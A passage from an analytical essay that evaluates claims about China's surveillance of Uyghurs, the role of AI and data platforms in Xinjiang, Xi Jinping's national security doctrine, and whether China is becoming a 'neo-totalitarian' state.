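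Some later equipment is designed to respond to ethnicity itself. IPVM's *Hikvision, Pelco Cameras Pictured in CBS Feature on Xinjiang* reports that the Chinese manufacturers Hikvision and Dahua have made cameras designed to detect Uyghurs. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, describe a study by C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, of government purchasing. The study includes about 134,000 records from Xinjiang, mostly from 2020 to 2025. Its documents, which also cover other regions, include the phrase "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". This goes further than the 2017 app, since most of the behaviours it flagged as suspicious were neutral as to ethnicity and religion.

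Language models are the main new element. During 2025 many local police bureaus announced that they had added DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to their systems. Ryan and colleagues cite Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, whose police said their platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Older AI could already find a face in a crowd. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. A language model could help with the slower work of reading and connecting many records.

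The models that matter most for Uyghurs may be those that can process their language. According to Ryan and colleagues, the state is paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and is already testing some. Commercial models handle these languages poorly, so censors still rely on human reviewers. If the new models work, the police could search private conversations for religious or political content without having to find enough Uyghur speakers to read them.

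Other recent reports describe more specific uses:

- C4ADS (2026) found a 2024 contract for a vocational school in Yanqi, Xinjiang, with facial recognition equipment to track students' movements, meals and compliance with curfew in real time.
- Chinascope, summarising a Deutsche Welle report of May 2026, describes a police system that sends an alert when certain foreign correspondents enter a district. It also maps who associates with whom from camera footage. Police in one Shanghai district sought a comparable system for about $200,000.
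- Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports from a police equipment fair in Beijing where firms showed cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even "core motivation".

These sources are not equally reliable. A contract is good evidence that an agency wanted something, but not that it works. The claim about motivation is a sales pitch. Ryan and colleagues warn that police and vendors both gain from exaggerating. They judge that the use of generative AI in Chinese urban surveillance was still at a fairly early stage in late 2025.

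### How much depends on technology

The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) gives technology the leading role, calling it the "enabling infrastructure" of the abuses. New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China* offers supporting evidence, reporting that Chinese technology firms have received billions of dollars in state capital since 2014 to build the "re-education" system.

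The opposing view is that control in Xinjiang depends mainly on people, and much of the evidence for it comes from the Human Rights Watch study that made the platform famous. The study reports that from 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents. From October 2016 a further campaign, "Becoming Family", required officials to stay regularly in Muslim homes. Police stations stood on street corners across the region. One official complained that colleagues had red eyes from supplying the platform with data. A university interview (UTS 2021) also lists checkpoints and "interpersonal monitoring" alongside the technology. It gives a figure of 533,000 people formally prosecuted between 2017 and 2020, which required police, prosecutors and judges as well as software.

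Each side is right about some of the platform's steps. People gather much of the data, make the visits, decide on detention and run the camps. China also had informants, household registration and secret personal files long before it had facial recognition. But no network of informants could compare the fuel purchases, phone accounts and electricity bills of a whole region and produce more than 24,000 names in a week. Without the platform, mass internment would still have been possible, but the authorities would have had to choose detainees more slowly or more crudely, perhaps by village or by quota.

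Technology also lets the state watch its own officials. The app logs an officer's location with each report and scores officials on how well they complete their tasks. An official who might have spared a neighbour therefore has to enter an excuse that a superior can check. Julienne's description of the digital lock leaves out this monitoring, but it may have mattered a great deal because the campaign relied on so many reluctant or exhausted people.

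The available evidence probably makes technology look more important than it is. Cameras and software leave contracts, code and sales brochures that researchers abroad can study, whereas a conversation between an official and a frightened family usually leaves no public record. Julienne avoids this bias by treating technology as one of three locks, with the camps as an additional measure. The physical lock is the weaker part of his scheme because he describes it only as police and paramilitaries, though civilian officials did much of the watching inside people's homes.

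Control in Xinjiang may be shifting from people to machines. Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce a law as broad as the one on ethnic unity. The 200,000 officials are a reason to doubt that only AI can do so, though Human Rights Watch wondered in 2019 how long such an effort could last. By 2026 many of the camps had closed, according to a Financial Times article summarised in *The Uyghur Reader*, a digest from the Uyghur Human Rights Project, which also cites warnings that surveillance and forced labour continue. The contract for the school in Yanqi shows what a shift towards machines could look like, with equipment checking meals and curfews instead of staff, though somebody still has to act when a student is missing.

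## The security state and the claim of a new totalitarianism

Julienne's largest claim is about China as a whole. The thesis summary published by Inalco contains an argument for it in four steps:

1. Chinese counterterrorism has changed greatly over twenty years, above all since Xi took power in 2012.
2. It now reaches far beyond terrorism.
3. It is the extreme form, or "paroxysm", of a security state that exists across China.
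4. It therefore shows where the regime is heading, which is down a "neo-totalitarian path".

The camps and the police data platform show how far counterterrorism reached, but Xi inherited a security apparatus that was already growing. *Le tournant sécuritaire du Parti communiste chinois* (Genevaz, 2020), a research note for IRSEM, traces the state's priority on "social stability" to the crushing of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Xinjiang's security budget was rising steeply before Xi took over. He gave the apparatus a doctrine that justified its entry into almost any field.

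### National security and the Party

Julienne attributes the doctrine partly to how Xi came to power. He writes that in 2012 Xi's rival Bo Xilai was conspiring against him with the support of Zhou Yongkang, who had dominated the security apparatus since 2007. Both men later received life sentences for corruption and abuse of power. Xi removed Zhou's followers from the security agencies and replaced them with his own allies.

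Xi's concept of national security covers every kind of threat, including economic, cultural and ideological ones, from inside and outside the country. In 2014 he set up the National Security Commission, which he chairs and which sits above all other Party and state security bodies. A National Security Law followed in 2015. Julienne argues that the concept protects the Party's political security more than the nation's.

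The text of the 2015 law supports Julienne. Its definition of national security puts the state's political power first, ahead of sovereignty, territorial integrity and the people's welfare. The next article calls the people's security the "purpose" of the effort, but political security the "fundamental" part. Beijing would answer that the Party and the people have the same interests, but that assumes what is in dispute.

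Genevaz reaches a similar view of the concept and explains better how it works. In 2014 Xi listed eleven domains of security, from the military to culture and ecology. Earlier Chinese concepts had been vague, and she argues that the list let Xi turn this one into policy. By 2020 he chaired eleven central commissions, five of them on security. She writes that leaders in a democracy present exceptional measures as temporary and have to account for them, whereas an authoritarian government has less need to do so, and exceptional measures can become normal.

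Her main example is Wuhan. In early January 2020 the provincial health agency stopped tests on samples of the new disease and made it harder to report cases. The authorities punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had tried to raise the alarm, and the leadership later sent 10,000 soldiers to the province. Sending soldiers is weak evidence of totalitarianism, since France also used its army against Covid. The silencing of doctors is better evidence, and it helps Julienne's argument because Wuhan is an overwhelmingly Han city with no separatist movement.

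Xi also changed who commands the People's Armed Police, a force of about 500,000. It used to answer to both the police ministry and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which runs the army. In March 2018, a reform gave the Commission sole command. Julienne and Lagraulet (2022), in *Modernisation de l’Armée populaire de libération*, describe the change as "militarisation". The force handed its forestry, gold and hydroelectric units to civilian bodies and absorbed the coastguard. It kept three main tasks: internal stability and counterterrorism, the defence of China's maritime claims, and support for the army in war.

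Democracies can also give an internal security force military status, as France does with its gendarmerie. It matters more that the police minister lost the power to deploy armed units of his own. After the Zhou Yongkang affair, removing that power looks like a precaution against rivals at least as much as against terrorists. Julienne and Lagraulet call the army and the armed police the Party's "assurance-vie" (life insurance).

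In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, which Julienne describes as simply the extension of Xi's concept to the territory. Terrorism is one of the law's four main offences, alongside secession, subversion and collusion with foreign forces. Beijing also opened a security office there that does not answer to the city's authorities. It then cut the share of directly elected seats in the legislature from half to about a fifth and had a committee vet candidates for "patriotism". Pro-democracy candidates had won majorities in 17 of 18 districts in the November 2019 local elections.

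The aim predates Xi's rule. Genevaz recalls a similar bill in 2003, which Beijing abandoned when it saw how unpopular it was. In 2020, Beijing was willing to go ahead despite opposition. Hong Kong is good evidence that one doctrine applies in very different places. It also shows that the doctrine can be applied more selectively, since police there arrested chosen opponents and courts tried them, without the internment of a tenth of the population.

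### Counterterrorism abroad

According to Inalco, Julienne identifies three aims of Chinese counterterrorism abroad: to protect the New Silk Roads (the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's infrastructure and trade programme), to answer critics of China's conduct in Xinjiang, and to neutralise the Uyghur diasporas, which Beijing regards "as a whole" as a threat.

*Terror overseas*, a 2016 study by the European Council on Foreign Relations, counts 18 attacks that killed 40 Chinese citizens abroad in about a decade, including three railway executives at a hotel in Mali. Most of the victims were bystanders, and only a minority of the attacks were reprisals for Chinese policy. China's 2015 counterterrorism law allows the army and the armed police to go on missions abroad. Julienne and Lagraulet also point to an April 2022 agreement under which the Solomon Islands can ask for Chinese police or troops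 to keep order. The agreement has little to do with terrorism, and they doubt that Beijing would want to send forces.

Ifri (2026) finds that Beijing is gradually building its own security architecture in the Central Asian states of Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan. This gives China more influence over the two countries' internal stability and sharpens its quiet rivalry with Russia.

The thesis summary puts protection against threats first among the three aims, whereas ECFR concludes that Beijing cares most about winning foreign approval for its policy in Xinjiang. When Chinese diplomats complain about "double standards" in counterterrorism, they are indirectly referring to Western criticism of that policy. China's conduct at the United Nations mostly supports ECFR's ranking. Beijing got ETIM onto the UN sanctions list in 2002, but in 2016 it blocked the listing of the head of Jaish-e-Mohammad,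 a Pakistani jihadist group, as a favour to Pakistan. Good relations with Pakistan also help protect the thousands of Chinese who live there, however. Genevaz notes the awkwardness of Beijing taking part in international cooperation against terrorism while telling critics that Xinjiang is an internal matter.

China puts pressure on the Uyghur diaspora along the routes Uyghurs take out of the country. An article in War on the Rocks explains that Uyghurs began travelling to Syria through South-East Asia and Turkey after Beijing tightened its Central Asian borders. Police cooperation and extradition therefore became important in China's dealings with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Turkey. Some of the travellers joined armed groups. Registration records cited by ECFR show that 114 Uyghurs from China joined Islamic State between mid-2013 and mid-2014, and media estimates put the number of Uyghurs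 in all armed groups in Syria at a few thousand.

Many others were just leaving China. In February 2025 Thailand sent back 40 Uyghur men it had held for more than ten years. They cannot have fought in Syria in that time, and Beijing's insistence on their return strongly supports Julienne's phrase "as a whole".

The aims can also conflict. In August 2015, weeks after Thailand had deported about a hundred Uyghurs, a bomb at a Bangkok shrine killed five Chinese tourists. Many people suspected revenge, though nobody has proved it. *Terrorist Organisations and Conservative Islamic Influencers are Capitalising on Sinophobia*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the jihadist threat to China is still limited but that the repression of Uyghurs has made China a more prominent target. This resembles the "vicious circle" that Julienne and his co-authors saw inside Xinjiang.

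### What triggered the change of 2017

The rival explanation starts from those same fighters in Syria. In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression*, Greitens, Lee and Yazici (2020) ask why the Party turned to collective detention and mass re-education in early 2017, when the worst attacks had come in 2013 and 2014. They argue that Beijing's view of the threat had changed. Between 2014 and 2016, contacts between Uyghurs and foreign militants went from a theoretical risk to a real one, and officials came to think that China's Muslims were easier to recruit than they had believed. Officials then tried to "inoculate" a whole population. This explanation doesn't justify the policy, and it could hold even if the threat was smaller than Beijing thought.

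Julienne's account explains the direction of policy better than its timing. If the cause is the nature of Xi's regime, mass internment could have begun in 2014. Greitens, Lee and Yazici explain the delay, but have more trouble explaining measures with no obvious connection to Syria, such as birth control and the destruction of shrines. Both accounts can be partly true. Genevaz in effect combines them, since she accepts the foreign trigger and adds a domestic one. In her view, the harsher policy was also an admission that years of subsidies had failed to bring calm.

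Three kinds of evidence could help to separate the explanations.

The most direct evidence of the leaders' motives would be what they told one another before 2017. In secret speeches from 2014, which The New York Times published in part in 2019, Xi warned that militants trained in Syria and Afghanistan could attack Xinjiang at any time. The speeches suggest that the fear of foreign militants was sincere, but they also date it to almost three years before the camps filled. Beijing announced Chen Quanguo's appointment to Xinjiang on 29 August 2016, the day before a suicide bomber attacked the Chinese embassy in Kyrgyzstan, so the bombing can't explain the choice of Chen.

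A second test is whom the police singled out. The data platform supports both sides. It flagged people for long stays abroad, which suggests a fear of foreign networks, and for unusual electricity use, which fits a state that wants to know everything.

The third is what happened after the danger receded. Islamic State lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019. The camps began to close around then, but the UN office saw signs of a shift from the camps to prisons, and the ethnic unity law of 2026 extends cultural control well beyond Xinjiang. This persistence fits Julienne's account better, but it isn't decisive, because large security bureaucracies tend to persist after the fears that led to their creation have faded.

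On present evidence, Greitens, Lee and Yazici explain the timing of the change better than Julienne does, but he better explains why it went so far and lasted.

### Authoritarian or totalitarian

In the 2021 article, Julienne writes that the Party is on the road to "a new totalitarianism", but he does not define the term. In the standard account, published in 1956, Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features of a totalitarian dictatorship. Authoritarian regimes, by contrast, tolerate limited pluralism, have no elaborate guiding ideology and usually prefer their subjects passive to mobilised, according to the political scientist Juan Linz's classic description. The table compares the evidence in Julienne's article with the six features.

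| Feature | Xinjiang | China as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology covering all of life | Repression of traditional and religious practices | "The Party leads everything"; pressure on academics to follow the official line |
| One mass party, usually under one leader | As in the rest of China | Yes, with no limit on presidential terms since 2018 |
| Terror by police and Party | Massive, indiscriminate internment | Purges of officials; repression of the opposition in Hong Kong |
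| Control of the media | As in the rest of China | Official media told to "love" and "protect" the Party |
| Control of armed force | Large police and paramilitary presence | Sole military command of the armed police |
| Central direction of the economy | Forced labour | Pressure on state and private firms |

Three of these features, the single party, controlled media and Party army, do little to show a change, because China already had them in the 1990s, when most scholars called it authoritarian. The economic evidence is weak, since private firms still produce more than half of China's output. The case for a new totalitarianism therefore depends mainly on ideology and terror. Both are evident in Xinjiang. For the rest of the country, Julienne has much less evidence of terror but good evidence on ideology and one-man rule. For instance, a new official history of the Party gives a quarter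 of its 531 pages to Xi's years and a single page to the Cultural Revolution, which had a whole chapter in earlier editions.

Julienne is not alone in using the totalitarian label, and other scholars have applied it to China as a whole. *Xi Jinping ou le retour du totalitarisme* bases the claim on the anti-corruption campaign, the attack on NGOs, religions and minorities, and the cult of personality. The American political scientist David Shambaugh calls the period since 2012 a "neo-totalitarian era", according to CFR's *Totalism and State-Society Relations in China*. In November 2022, the French journal Esprit ran an article on why the Party, in the words of Eurozine's *Totalitarian China* (2022), "passes the test of totalitarianism". The label remains contested. In a debate that month, the historian David Ownby described the recent Party congress as almost a taboo subject inside China,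 according to Le Grand Continent's *Mardi du Grand Continent 15 novembre compte rendu* (2022). The summary takes this as a sign that totalitarianism is taking hold, but notes that the growth of a middle class works against this.

CFR usefully separates totalitarianism from "totalism", the political scientist Tang Tsou's term for a state that recognises no limit on its reach into society, whether or not it intervenes everywhere. China as a whole fits that description well. During the Covid lockdowns officials sealed Han families into their apartment blocks, but those controls ended, whereas in Xinjiang the state has used the same reach continuously for years.

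### Whether Xinjiang can stand for China

Julienne's word "paroxysm" creates a difficulty for his own conclusion, because a paroxysm is an extreme, and an extreme case need not show where the rest of China is heading. Xinjiang differs from most of the country in ways that plausibly caused the harshness: a large Muslim population, a history of separatism, real attacks and a border with Afghanistan. Police equipment that sounds an alarm for "non-Han persons" is evidence that the state treats ethnic groups differently. Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs shows what it is able and willing to do to people it fears, but it is a poor guide to how it will treat the Han majority.

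Some of the methods have spread. Chen brought experience from Tibet to Xinjiang, police across the country are buying similar data systems, and Hong Kong received its own version of the doctrine. But indiscriminate internment has not spread to the Han provinces in the decade since Chen's appointment, and the argument would be much stronger if it had. In a text for Ifri at the time of the 20th Party Congress (2022), Julienne predicted that Xi, with no safeguards left and every digital tool at his disposal, would push back "new frontiers of totalitarianism". Four years later, surveillance has advanced about as he expected, but mass terror has not spread. The term "security state" is therefore well supported for the whole country, while "neo-totalitarian" describes Xinjiang at its worst and remains a forecast for China as a whole.

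### Resentment inside the Party

Julienne does not think this control makes the regime safe. He writes that Xi's pressure on officials, universities, companies and civil society creates frustration and resentment, and that Xi responds only with more repression. He admits that the Party is a "black box". Genevaz likewise sees "great fragility" behind the tightening of power, though she calls the regime authoritarian and does not predict a totalitarian one.

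The 20th Congress, in October 2022, gave Xi a third term as leader without visible opposition. Before the congress, Doyon (2022), in *Le XXe Congrès du Parti communiste chinois*, had described the Party as ageing and increasingly opaque, and this opacity makes the lack of visible opposition hard to interpret. Froissart (2022), in *Chine : la crispation totalitaire*, wrote that the Party-state had never been so powerful but that nationalist ideology made its leaders deaf to popular suffering and anger.

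Within weeks people were expressing that anger in street protests. A fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people in November 2022, and many Chinese blamed the Covid restrictions. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where some demonstrators called on Xi to resign. The police tracked down participants, as Julienne would have expected, but the government also responded by dropping most of the restrictions in December. The protesters were mostly students and other ordinary citizens, so the protests are weak evidence of how people inside the Party felt.

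Xi's purges fit Julienne's picture of constant friction at the top. Xi removed his foreign and defence ministers in 2023. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Wang Chunning, who had commanded the People's Armed Police. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general. Xi had promoted most of these men, so putting the armed police under his own Commission had not given him commanders he could trust. The purges are weaker evidence of resentment, because the officers may have been corrupt, disloyal or on the losing side of a quarrel, and the Party has published too little for outsiders to tell which.
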